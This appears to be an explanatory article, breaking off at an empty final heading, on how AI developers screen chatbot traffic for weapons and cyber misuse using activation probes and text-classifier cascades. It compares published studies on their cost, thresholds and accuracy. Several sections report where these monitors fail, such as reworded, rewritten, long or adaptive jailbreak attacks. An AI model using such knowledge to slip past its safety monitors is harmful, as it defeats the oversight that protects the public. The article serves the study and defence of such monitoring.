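# How much AI traffic is screened by activation probes and how much by text classifiers

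## How a deployed model's traffic is monitored for misuse

Companies that offer large language models to the public check users' exchanges with the models for signs of misuse, such as help with a cyberattack or with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Two kinds of automated monitor can do this during a conversation. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads numbers from inside the model as it works and outputs a score for one property, such as cyber misuse. An external classifier is a separate language model that reads the text of the conversation and scores it for harm. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all say that they use probes. The amount of traffic each kind of monitor screens bears on whether the safety of deployed AI still depends mainly on how developers train their models or now depends on methods that look inside them.

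### One request, from prompt to account review

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write software that breaks into a company's server. The first obstacle is the model's own training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on judgments about which responses are better (preference training). This teaches it, among other things, to decline harmful requests, though imperfectly. In OpenAI's evaluations built from cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI credits new training techniques for the gain, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current training does not make refusals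 robust enough, so developers also need monitors.

The monitors run alongside the model and can check the prompt before the model answers, the response token by token as the model produces it (a token is a word or a piece of one), or both. If a monitor's score passes a set limit, the system can cut off the response. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also describes a milder measure, which is to steer the response elsewhere by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation. Anthropic stops Claude from responding at all only in what it calls a narrow set of cases.

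Anthropic may later review the account behind a request, whether or not it blocked the request. It looks for patterns of violations and can warn the user or close the account. It also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together, since some misuse looks harmless in a single exchange. For the same reason, in June 2026 it began requiring 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models, with exceptions for some business customers. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its staff cannot read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and a log records every access. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a variant in which automated systems still analyse traffic across sessions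 and accounts, but the flags go to the customer's own staff.

This slower layer is hard to include in a percentage of requests because its unit of review is an account or a pattern spread over weeks.

### Activations and the linear probe

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer recomputes in turn. The model uses these activations to choose the next token. A probe reuses them for one small extra calculation, so it takes little compute.

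In a linear probe that calculation is a weighted sum plus a constant, turned into a score between 0 and 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper behind Anthropic's current design, start from this form:

score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The x's are the activations at one token, the w's are the weights, and b is the constant. The sigmoid function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Developers collect exchanges labeled harmful or harmless, then adjust w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible.

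In a toy model with three activations per token, a probe might have weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −2.0 and a constant of −0.5. If the activations at one token are 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, multiplying them by the weights gives 3.0, −0.5 and −1.0, which add up to 1.5. Adding the constant gives 1.0, so the score is σ(1.0), or about 0.73. If the activations at another token are 0.2, 1.0 and 0.5, the total including the constant is −0.7 and the score is about 0.33. With a limit of 0.5, the probe would flag only the first token.

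Real probes use thousands of activations and differ in which layers they take them from. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations of every layer, while Kramár and colleagues used one layer from the middle of the model. A probe also needs a rule for combining the scores of many tokens, so that one odd token doesn't get a whole conversation flagged. Anthropic's probe smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens. The simplest probe in the Google study averages over the entire prompt, while others in that study are nonlinear because they put a small neural network before the final sum.

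### Monitors that read text, and a loose contrast

External classifiers differ in how much of the conversation they read. An input classifier reads only the user's prompt, and an output classifier reads only the model's response. An exchange classifier reads both, which helps when a response looks harmless on its own but harmful alongside the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues used their standard input classifier as an exchange classifier without any special training.

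Monitors differ in what they read (activations or text) and in which side of the conversation they cover. The choice is often described as "probe versus output classifier", which mixes these two differences. A probe can monitor inputs, and all the probes in the Google study did. At Anthropic, a probe follows the whole exchange while the model is responding, and the second stage is an exchange classifier, which also covers both sides. If an exchange reaches the second stage, its final score is a blend of the probe's score and the classifier's.

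Some of the imprecision may come from Anthropic's own summary. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* contrasts the new second stage with a previous system that screened "just outputs", but elsewhere describes that system as having separate input and output classifiers.

The output classifier in that earlier system ended in a weighted sum and a sigmoid, as a linear probe does. But it computed the sum on the activations of a second language model, which Anthropic had trained for the purpose and had to run in addition to the first. A probe uses the activations of the model that is answering the user. The valid distinction is therefore between probes and external classifiers, regardless of whether they screen inputs or outputs.

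### Thresholds, cascades and shadow deployment

A monitor flags a request when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also produces more false positives, which are innocent requests that get flagged. In a post on Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The threshold is hard to choose in cybersecurity because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, harmful prompts closely resemble common and valuable defensive requests.

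The trade-off is worse when misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If the monitor blocks every exchange it flags, it will block almost 10,000 harmless exchanges and at most 100 harmful ones.

The usual solution is a cascade, in which a first stage that needs little computation checks every exchange and passes on, or escalates, those it flags to a second stage that needs more. If the second stage in the invented case also errs on 1% of the harmless exchanges that reach it, it blocks about 100 harmless exchanges and runs on about 10,000 exchanges instead of a million. Because a false alarm at the first stage now leads only to more computation and not to a refusal, the developer can set the first stage's threshold low. The flag rate is the share of traffic that the whole monitor blocks, and it can be far smaller than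 the share that the first stage escalates.

Cascades differ in which stage makes the final decision. In Anthropic's, every exchange above the probe's threshold goes to the second stage. Kramár and colleagues tested a version with two thresholds, in which the probe alone allows everything below the lower one and flags everything above the upper one, and a language model classifies only the uncertain cases between them. A count of escalations in this design would miss the cases the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, because they are flagged without being escalated.

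OpenAI uses the same general design to monitor its own training runs and evaluations. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers, another name for activation probes, that run at every token the model produces and escalate to automated investigators that use more compute. This traffic doesn't come from customers, so it isn't direct evidence of what share of customer requests is screened by probes.

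Before letting a monitor block anyone, a developer can test it in a shadow deployment, in which the monitor scores live traffic and the system records its decisions without acting on them. The records show how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary users, which is hard to learn from test sets because they seldom resemble real use. Cunningham and colleagues ran a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026.

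### From diagnostic instrument to production monitor

Probes began as research tools. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained linear classifiers on the layers of image-recognition networks to find out what usable information each layer held. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points, and they made sure that measuring did not affect the network. In one demonstration, they built a 128-layer network, too deep to train normally, and added a connection that skipped the first half. The network then trained, but the probes showed that the skipped half carried no useful signal. A misuse monitor adds a step that this work did not include, using the probe's output to block or allow traffic.

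Anthropic's first large published safeguard of this kind used text classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guarding Claude with an input classifier and an output classifier, both language models fine-tuned for the task. The researchers used a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for permitted and restricted content, to guide how they generated synthetic training examples. The output classifier scored the response at every token, so the system could stop it partway.

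Their prototype prioritized robustness and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, a rate too high for any company to deploy. For a second version, focused on chemical weapons, they expanded the list of permitted topics and chose thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false positives under fixed ceilings. One ceiling allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In a held-out test, the guarded model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model relying on its training alone.

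The classifiers increased computing by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The rise in refusals is about 19 conversations, so the figure is rough, and it applies to one version of the system. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.073% on production traffic for a later pair of input and output classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues also measured the effects of safety training and the classifiers, using a random sample of prompts from people they had paid to attack the prototype. About 16% of the attacks succeeded against a model without safety training, and about 14% succeeded against a model with it. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The researchers suspect that the 16% figure is low because attackers had changed the meaning of the questions, so the small effect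 of training is hard to interpret. Still, on these prompts the text classifiers reduced successful attacks far more than training did, without using the guarded model's activations.

### Why anyone wants the share

The interest in a percentage comes from forecasting questions, such as whether production safety in 2028 will still rest mainly on preference training or will have moved to methods that use model internals. Answering that requires a measure of which family of methods contributes most to a safety system, and developers' descriptions of their systems do not supply one. For example, OpenAI says that it added activation classifiers to its safeguards with GPT-5.6 and then, for Astra, invested further in the model layer, meaning trained refusals. A reader could take this as evidence for either answer.

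Developers can count the events that monitors produce, and these counts could give two indicators. The screened share is the share of traffic that a given kind of monitor scores at least once. Since one exchange can pass through several monitors, the screened shares of probes and external classifiers can add up to more than 100%. The escalation share is the share of all escalations that a given kind of monitor triggers. It is meant to better reflect a monitor's influence, because it counts only cases where the monitor's score changed what happened next.

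Both indicators compare probes with external classifiers, but the forecaster's question compares model internals with preference training. Neither indicator includes preference training, because it shapes every response the model gives and doesn't escalate any traffic.

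## Experiments comparing probes with language-model classifiers

A probe can take over work from an external classifier only if it separates harmful exchanges from harmless ones about as well. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme, have each tested this offline, on stored conversations that were already labelled. In all three studies, probes roughly matched small or medium-sized language models, and a probe combined with a language model usually beat either one alone. The studies' error rates can't be ranked together, because each study tried to detect different things and compared its probes with different classifiers.

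### Cost per token

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much computation a probe needs using Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. They assume the 27-billion-parameter version has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so a probe on every layer reads about 188,000 activations per token. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per activation, or about 377,000 per token. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so an external classifier built on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many as the probe.

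The exact ratio is uncertain. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) lists the larger Gemma model as having 62 layers of 5,376 activations, which would raise the probe's computation to about 667,000 operations and lower the ratio to 12,000. The paper's own probe reads one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. It needs only 16,384 operations per token, about a millionth of what an 8-billion-parameter classifier needs.

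These estimates leave out training. They also leave out the computation needed to produce the activations, because the guarded model does it anyway. This holds for a company that runs the model itself, but anyone who had only the text would first have to run a copy of the model.

### Training a probe on whole-exchange labels

Anthropic's probe has to score a response while the model is still writing it. But the training labels apply to whole exchanges, and a response can run for hundreds of harmless tokens before it turns harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore changed the standard training method in two ways.

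Another change smooths the probe's logits, which are its totals at each token before the sigmoid is applied. During training, the researchers average the logits of the last 16 tokens and then apply the sigmoid. A high score therefore requires evidence of harm over a stretch of text, and a single odd token has little effect. On live responses, they use a running average instead, blending each new logit into the previous average, so that the system has to store only one number.

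The other change is to the loss, the penalty that training minimizes. The standard loss is −ln(score) at each token of a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − score) at each token of a harmless one. Suppose two exchanges open with the same innocent paragraph, and only one goes on to give weapons instructions. Standard training would push that paragraph's scores up in one exchange and down in the other, so the probe would settle near 0.5 on text that contains nothing harmful.

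To avoid this, the researchers multiply the penalty at each token by a weight that depends on its smoothed logit z:

weight at token t = exp(zₜ / τ) ÷ (sum of exp(z / τ) over all tokens)

The constant τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour the highest logits. With a very large τ, all tokens would count almost equally.

In a hypothetical response of three tokens, smoothed logits of −3, −2 and 2 give weights of about 0.007, 0.018 and 0.976. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted penalty is about 0.18, compared with 1.77 if the tokens counted equally, so training does little to raise the low scores on the first two tokens. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted penalty is about 2.08, compared with 0.77 with equal weights. The weighting therefore penalizes confident false alarms heavily, which suits a monitor that can cut off a response at the first flag.

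A probe trained with neither change let the most attacks through. Either change alone improved the probe, and using both worked best. Windows much longer than 16 tokens made the probe worse, as did using fewer layers.

Anthropic trained the probe on labels from an external text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, so the probe learned partly to reproduce that classifier's judgments. Labels taken directly from the process that generated the training examples worked about as well, so the probe doesn't depend on that classifier.

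### Accuracy alone and in combination

For the main comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, people paid to attack the system, had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They included only exchanges from red-teamers whose work had not been used to train the classifiers. They compared a probe that read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 with two external classifiers, a "small" one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and an "extra-small" one about a third of that size. They set each monitor's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so that all the monitors were compared at the same refusal rate on ordinary chat.

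About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, which beat the extra-small classifier and almost matched the Haiku 4.5 one. The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests, though the paper doesn't report how many more. The equal refusal rate on WildChat doesn't reflect this difference because most ordinary chat has nothing to do with chemistry or biology. The test counts an attack as stopped if the monitor flags it at any point in the response, and the researchers note that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

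They then averaged the logits of pairs of monitors. The probe and the small classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either did alone, while combining the two external classifiers improved only modestly on the better one. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which tends to inflate the results. This probably matters little for the probe and the small classifier, because a plain 50–50 average was already close to the best weighting.

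The likely reason is that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. The researchers ranked the attacks by each monitor's score and found that the small classifier's ranking had a lower Spearman correlation with the probe's than with the extra-small classifier's. Suppose the threshold for flagging an exchange is a logit of 0, and the small classifier gives a harmful exchange −1. If the probe gives it 3, the average is 1 and the pair flags it. A second classifier that makes the same mistake as the first might give it −0.5, which would leave the average below 0.

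The extra information may not come from reading activations as such, because the probe drew on Claude Sonnet 4 while both external classifiers ran on smaller models. The paper doesn't report an ensemble of the small classifier with a text classifier of Sonnet's size. Such a classifier might also make different mistakes from the Haiku one, though it would need far more compute than a probe.

### Attacks on four complete systems

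Anthropic also paid red-teamers to attack four complete systems, because testing on a fixed set of old attacks can't show how a monitor holds up against people who adapt to it. Each attacker tried to find one strategy that would work on eight questions about dangerous weapons. A strategy counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

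| System | Guarded model | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Computing cost (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 150 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 27.8 |
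| Cascade with a probe as first stage | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 3.5 |

The system with the probe has the lowest rate, but testers found only one vulnerability in its 198,000 queries. If its true rate were the same as the text-only cascade's, they would find about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many queries, and one or none almost half the time. Even if its true rate were the same as the older pair's, they would find one or none about one time in nine. The figures are therefore consistent with the probe either improving robustness or making no difference.

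The guarded model also differed between tests, which the researchers think matters little because earlier work found that the classifiers account for most of a system's robustness. For the last two systems, they also replaced four of the eight questions, restructured the rewards and gave attackers practice questions with the grading criteria. Those changes should have made attackers more effective, so the comparison would understate the newer systems' robustness.

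In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, red-teamers found no strategy that got the system with the probe to answer all eight questions in half the detail of an unguarded model. The text-only cascade also passed this test in the paid programme, but expert attackers outside the programme later succeeded against it, with much effort and automated tools. Failure to find such a strategy in a paid programme is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

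The evidence on compute is much firmer. Suppose running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute. In the text-only cascade, a first stage that uses a third as much compute checks everything, and about 10% of traffic goes on to the Haiku classifier, for a total of about 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that. A probe uses almost no compute, so nearly all the compute in the probe cascade goes to running the Haiku classifier on the traffic the probe escalates. That was about 5.5% of live traffic, or 0.055 units, which is an eighth of the text-only cascade's total and matches the reduction the researchers report.

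### A cascade in which the probe can decide alone

Google's study is in some respects a harder test for probes. Kramár and colleagues looked for cyber misuse, where harmful and legitimate requests are especially similar, and their monitors received only the user's input. The study compared probes that read one layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash with three Gemini models given written instructions for classifying the input. Unlike Anthropic, Google did not fine-tune its classifiers for the task, though eight other sets of instructions did no better than the original.

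The researchers trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long, and tested them on nine kinds of data, including everyday prompts, innocent security questions, multi-turn conversations, known jailbreaks and very long prompts. They combined the nine error rates into one weighted average, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on an innocent security question. Each "test error" below is therefore a penalty score, not the share of prompts a monitor misjudges.

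| Monitor | Test error | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Missed multi-turn attacks | Missed long-context attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 13.51% | 6.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 20.85% | 13.42% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 26.25% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 0.7% | 27.41% | 55.41% |
| Mean linear probe | 6.18% | 1.05% | 63.32% | 99.13% |

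The mean linear probe, the simplest design, missed 99.13% of the attacks in long prompts. It averages its scores over the whole input, which here was hundreds of thousands of tokens long, so the harmful part had little effect on the average. The probe the researchers selected for further experiments passes the activations through a small neural network, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 3.03% of the attacks, fewer than any of the three language models. Training a probe directly on long prompts gave a test error of 2.38% but raised the training cost 22-fold.

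In the paper's results table, a variant of the selected probe has a test error of 2.50%, lower only than Flash Lite's, although the text claims that this variant outperforms all the language models. The claim may be left over from an earlier scoring rule that gave missed attacks a fifth of their present weight. Under that rule, two probes had errors of 0.87% and 0.88%, lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.94% and Flash's 1.32%. Whether a probe outperforms a language model here depends on how many missed attacks one would accept to avoid a false alarm.

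The researchers also tested their two-threshold cascade, in which the probe alone classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies those in between. To find good thresholds, they started with the language model classifying every case, then moved cases to the probe from both ends of its score range, beginning with those that added the least error. Some of these moves reduce the error because the probe correctly classifies some cases that the language model gets wrong.

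The best combination of the probe and Flash sent about 8% of cases to Flash and made fewer errors than either monitor alone. The probe decided the other 92% by itself, including the cases it scored as most harmful. Sending more cases to Flash made the results worse. An appendix gives the share sent to Flash as about 3% for what appears to be the same setting, so the exact figure is unclear, but the probe decided over 90% of cases either way.

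The error bars are wide, and most of them overlap. The researchers trained each probe design 100 times from random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate data, so a probe's error bar shows how much the result might change if they repeated the whole process. But a language model's error bar reflects only the uncertainty from using a limited number of test prompts. The selected probe beat the linear ones in every simulated repetition, which supports its advantage over them, but the evidence can't establish that the cascade is better than Flash alone.

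None of the methods greatly reduced the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor, according to the paper. Google still used the findings when it added probes to Gemini.

### The gap at a strict threshold

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations rather than misuse. In a high-stakes conversation, a language model's answer could have serious consequences for someone, as when a user asks for medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples generated by GPT-4o, then tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. GPT-4o also supplied the labels, so the probes may have learned its particular criteria for high stakes, although human annotators largely agreed with its labels.

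The paper's main measure is AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation above a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The best probe averaged 0.916, and Llama-3.3-70B, which classified the text by following written instructions, averaged 0.929. Another table in the paper gives 0.970 for the same language model, so the gap may be wider than 0.013.

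AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a monitor that blocks users needs a strict one. When the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. They conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models could be used alone where false alarms directly affect users. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 20% to 40% of low-stakes conversations, the probes caught far more of the high-stakes ones. That many false alarms would be intolerable in a monitor that blocks people but can be acceptable in one that only flags conversations for a further check.

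Some of the probe's mistakes came from relying partly on alarming words. It classified a question about leaving through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency". The probe did not rely only on such words, since a simple classifier based on word counts did much worse overall.

The researchers also tested a cascade. It sent the cases nearest to the probe's median score, where they expected its predictions to be least certain, to a language model and averaged the two scores. With most language models, this matched the accuracy of running the model on everything while using a half to a third of the compute. Some pairings were more accurate than either monitor alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two. Only the strongest language model, Llama-3.3-70B, gained no accuracy from being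 combined with the probe. These results support the idea that the two kinds of monitor complement each other. However, the researchers advise against routing by the median in a real deployment, where the aim would be to pass on the high-stakes cases and not just the uncertain ones.

Labeled data from the deployment setting also helped the probe. As few as 32 examples from a test dataset's own source improved it noticeably, and with more examples it outperformed Llama-3.3-70B. This comparison favors the probe because the researchers did not give the language models the same examples. Tillman and Mossing, also in 2025, found that some probes on GPT-4o were better than written instructions even without data from the deployment setting. McKenzie and colleagues, who mention this result, suggest that those probes had an easier task because their training data more closely resembled the test data.

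### Results on harder prompts

Papers from the second half of 2026 give further reasons to discount high offline scores. Almost any monitor scores very well when test prompts resemble its training data. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), activation monitors reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on such prompts, and a classifier based on word statistics reached 0.96 to 0.98. *Latent Undertow* (2026) examines how ordinary typing errors disrupt probes, starting with one that scores 0.998 on clean text.

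The more informative test in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors* used prompts reworded so that harmful requests looked innocent and innocent ones looked harmful. The guarded models typically refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. At the same false-alarm rate, an activation monitor called Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful prompts. It did worse than the model's own refusals in 13 of the 15 models tested and better in none. The other experiments did not include a comparison with the model's trained refusals.

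The same study found one clear advantage for activations. On one group of altered prompts, a probe trained on 2,000 labeled examples per class beat a classifier that used embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) by 0.11 AUROC, and it did so in all 15 models. With 500 examples per class, the embedding classifier was slightly ahead of the best activation monitor, at 0.80 to 0.77.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) examines what probes detect beyond the words in a prompt. On XSTest, where both harmful and harmless prompts contain alarming words, probes on four models scored between 0.878 and 0.931, while the best classifier based on words alone scored 0.728. On OR-Bench, a second set written by different people in a different way, the same probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840, and the word classifier scored 0.640. For one of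 the four models, the probe's advantage over the word classifier on OR-Bench was too small to be sure of. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not. The paper describes this as partly reproducing an earlier negative result by Wang and colleagues.

A probe can also score well by detecting a prompt's topic rather than harm. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined two probes on different layers of a model. The middle-layer probe detected harm in plainly worded prompts, blocking 89 of 100, but failed against attacks adapted to the defences. The earlier-layer probe was better at telling two harmless collections of text apart (0.866) than at telling harmful prompts from benign ones (0.643), so it was largely a topic detector. A similar tendency could explain why Anthropic's probe flags more benign science, although the paper on that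 probe doesn't investigate the cause. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work to argue that even a score of 0.998 need not mean that a monitor identifies malicious content.

None of these papers tested the probes that Anthropic or Google run, so their error rates don't apply to those systems. The papers all found that scores fall when prompts don't resemble the training data, which matches Google's own results. The selected Gemini probe missed 8.58% of ordinary short attacks and 42.46% of those that another Gemini model had rewritten. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on the rewritten attacks but missed only 20.65%.

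### Why the probe goes first and the classifier stays

The first stage of a cascade runs on every token of every exchange, so the amount of compute it uses matters more than anything else about it. It also has to miss very little, because exchanges it lets through never reach the second stage. Probes suit this job well because they use almost no extra compute, and at a loose threshold they catch most of what they would miss at a strict one.

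False alarms that remain at the end of the cascade become refusals. In the test, the selected Gemini probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If it blocked users on its own at that threshold, it would refuse 7,000 of every million harmless requests. A language model that rechecks the flagged cases can clear many of them, including the legitimate questions about chemistry or security that probes tend to flag.

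The second stage also adds evidence that the probe lacks, which is why Anthropic's system keeps the probe's score after escalation instead of replacing it:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

On escalated exchanges, the decision depends on both monitors' scores. If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is −0.25. With a limit of 0, the system would allow the exchange, although the probe alone would have blocked it. If the classifier's logit were −2, the combined score would be 0.2 and the system would still block the exchange.

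In Anthropic's tests, averaging the outputs of a probe and an external classifier on every exchange worked better than using either alone. If external classifiers took as little compute as probes, a developer could run both on all traffic and would not need a first stage. The probe therefore goes first because it takes less compute. McKenzie and colleagues similarly say that cascades remain worthwhile even if the probe is less accurate than the language model that follows it. A developer could sensibly have a probe screen all of its traffic while trusting the external classifier more.

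## One month of counts from live Claude traffic

How often a probe escalates ordinary traffic depends on what users ask, so test sets can't measure it. The closest published measurement comes from the shadow deployment that Cunningham and colleagues ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe scored every exchange and escalated about 5.5% of them, or 55,000 per million, to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The whole system flagged 0.05%, or about 500 per million.

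Treating the 5.5% as a share of exchanges is an assumption. The researchers define the 0.05% as a share of queries, but they describe the 5.5% only as a share of "traffic", which could also mean tokens. If long exchanges set off the probe more often than short ones, the share of tokens would differ from the share of exchanges.

### The threshold and the weighted score

The 5.5% escalation rate partly reflects Anthropic's choice of threshold, which it could have changed without retraining the probe. In one of the paper's offline tests, a cascade of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than the Haiku classifier alone, with a hundredth of the compute. Nearly all the compute in such a cascade goes to the Haiku classifier, so the probe must have escalated only about 1% of exchanges. Anthropic chose a looser threshold for live traffic.

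In the final score for escalated exchanges, the probe's logit was weighted 0.55 and the classifier's 0.45. The researchers don't explain why they gave the probe slightly more weight.

A monitor's influence on the outcome depends on how much its logit varies as well as on its weight, so the probe's larger weight doesn't mean it had more influence. Every escalated exchange has already scored above the probe's threshold, so the probe's logits cover a narrower range than they would across all traffic. Suppose they run from 1 to 3 among escalated exchanges, while the classifier's run from −8 to 8. The probe could then shift the final score by at most 1.1 and the classifier by up to 7.2, so the classifier would determine almost every outcome. Anthropic hasn't published the actual ranges, so the weights alone can't show which monitor decided more cases.

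### The cascade without a probe

In Anthropic's earlier text-only cascade, the small language model in the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the next stage. The researchers set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data. They don't say how they set the probe's threshold.

The drop from 10% to 5.5% could mean the probe is better at recognising harmless exchanges. It could also come from a stricter threshold or a different mix of requests, since the earlier cascade guarded Claude Opus 4. The two percentages are therefore weak evidence of which first stage is more accurate.

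One first stage read activations and the other read text, but both scored all the traffic and triggered every escalation, as any first-stage monitor would.

### Differences between the paper and the post

Cunningham and colleagues define the flag rate as the proportion of queries refused. In its post about the paper, Anthropic calls the same 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The two rates differ if some of the flagged queries were harmful. If 100 of the 500 flags per million queries were real attempts to get help with weapons, the refusal rate on harmless queries would be about 0.04%. Anthropic hasn't published the number of real attempts. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, 0.05% is best read as an approximate upper limit on the rate of wrongful refusals.

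The accounts also differ on whether the system was blocking anyone. The paper describes a shadow deployment, which blocks no one, while the post describes "one month of deployment". In a third version, an appendix to the paper gives refusal rates for four systems, including this one, and says they come from the first week after deployment to production traffic. The shadow month and the first live week may both have produced 0.05%, or one of the descriptions may be imprecise.

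Live blocking could change the count because it changes what users do next. Someone whose request is blocked may rephrase it and set off the monitor again, or may give up, while in a shadow deployment the same person gets an answer and carries on. The paper also doesn't say whether an older classifier was blocking Sonnet 4.5 traffic during the month. If one was, it would have cut some exchanges short, and the new system would not have screened the rest of those exchanges.

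### The comparison with 0.38%

The paper and the post both compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for their text classifiers, a drop of 87%. But the 0.38% includes only the refusals that the classifiers added, not all the traffic they flagged. It also applies only to chemical weapons, while the newer system covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons too. Anthropic's February 2025 post on the older system noted that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant.

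Other baselines give very different results. Sharma and colleagues also applied their improved method to the wider set of weapons and reported a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report production refusal rates for three systems they built before adding the probe.

| Baseline | Rate | How the probe system's 0.05% compares |
|---|---|---|
| Original text classifiers, all four weapon types | 1.74% | 97% lower |
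| Original text classifiers, chemical weapons only | 0.38% (added refusals) | 87% lower |
| Later pair of input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 32% lower |
| Single exchange classifier | 0.038% | 32% higher |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 0.036% | 39% higher |

The system with the probe flagged about 140 more queries per million than the text-only cascade it replaced. The probe may be one reason, since it flagged more benign scientific requests in offline tests and its score still counts after escalation. However, the systems guarded different models, probably at different times, so the difference may be unrelated to the probe. The production figures show that a system with a probe can keep refusals very low, but not that the probe lowered them.

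### How much compute the probe saved

The paper puts the new system's overhead, the compute that its monitors add to what Claude already uses, at 3.5% of the last generation's. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the original classifiers added 23.7% to the compute Claude uses. If the last-generation pair in the newer paper added about as much, the new system would add 3.5% of 23.7%, or about 0.8%.

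That is close to the "roughly 1%" in Anthropic's post, though the agreement is loose. The 23.7% is an estimate that the researchers made by applying assumed costs per token to a sample of Claude.ai queries. The post's figure is for Claude Opus 4 traffic, but the shadow deployment ran on Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet models cost less to run than Opus models, so the same external classifier probably adds a larger percentage to the cost of Sonnet 4.5.

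Anthropic also reports a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to its single exchange classifier, but only part of this comes from the probe. The text-only cascade had already reduced compute 5.4-fold, partly through a newer classifier model and a more efficient pipeline. Replacing the cascade's first stage with the probe gave a further reduction of about eightfold, part of which depends on the probe's lower escalation rate. If the probe had also passed on 10% of traffic, it would have reduced compute about 4.3-fold.

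### Missing traffic and unknown violations

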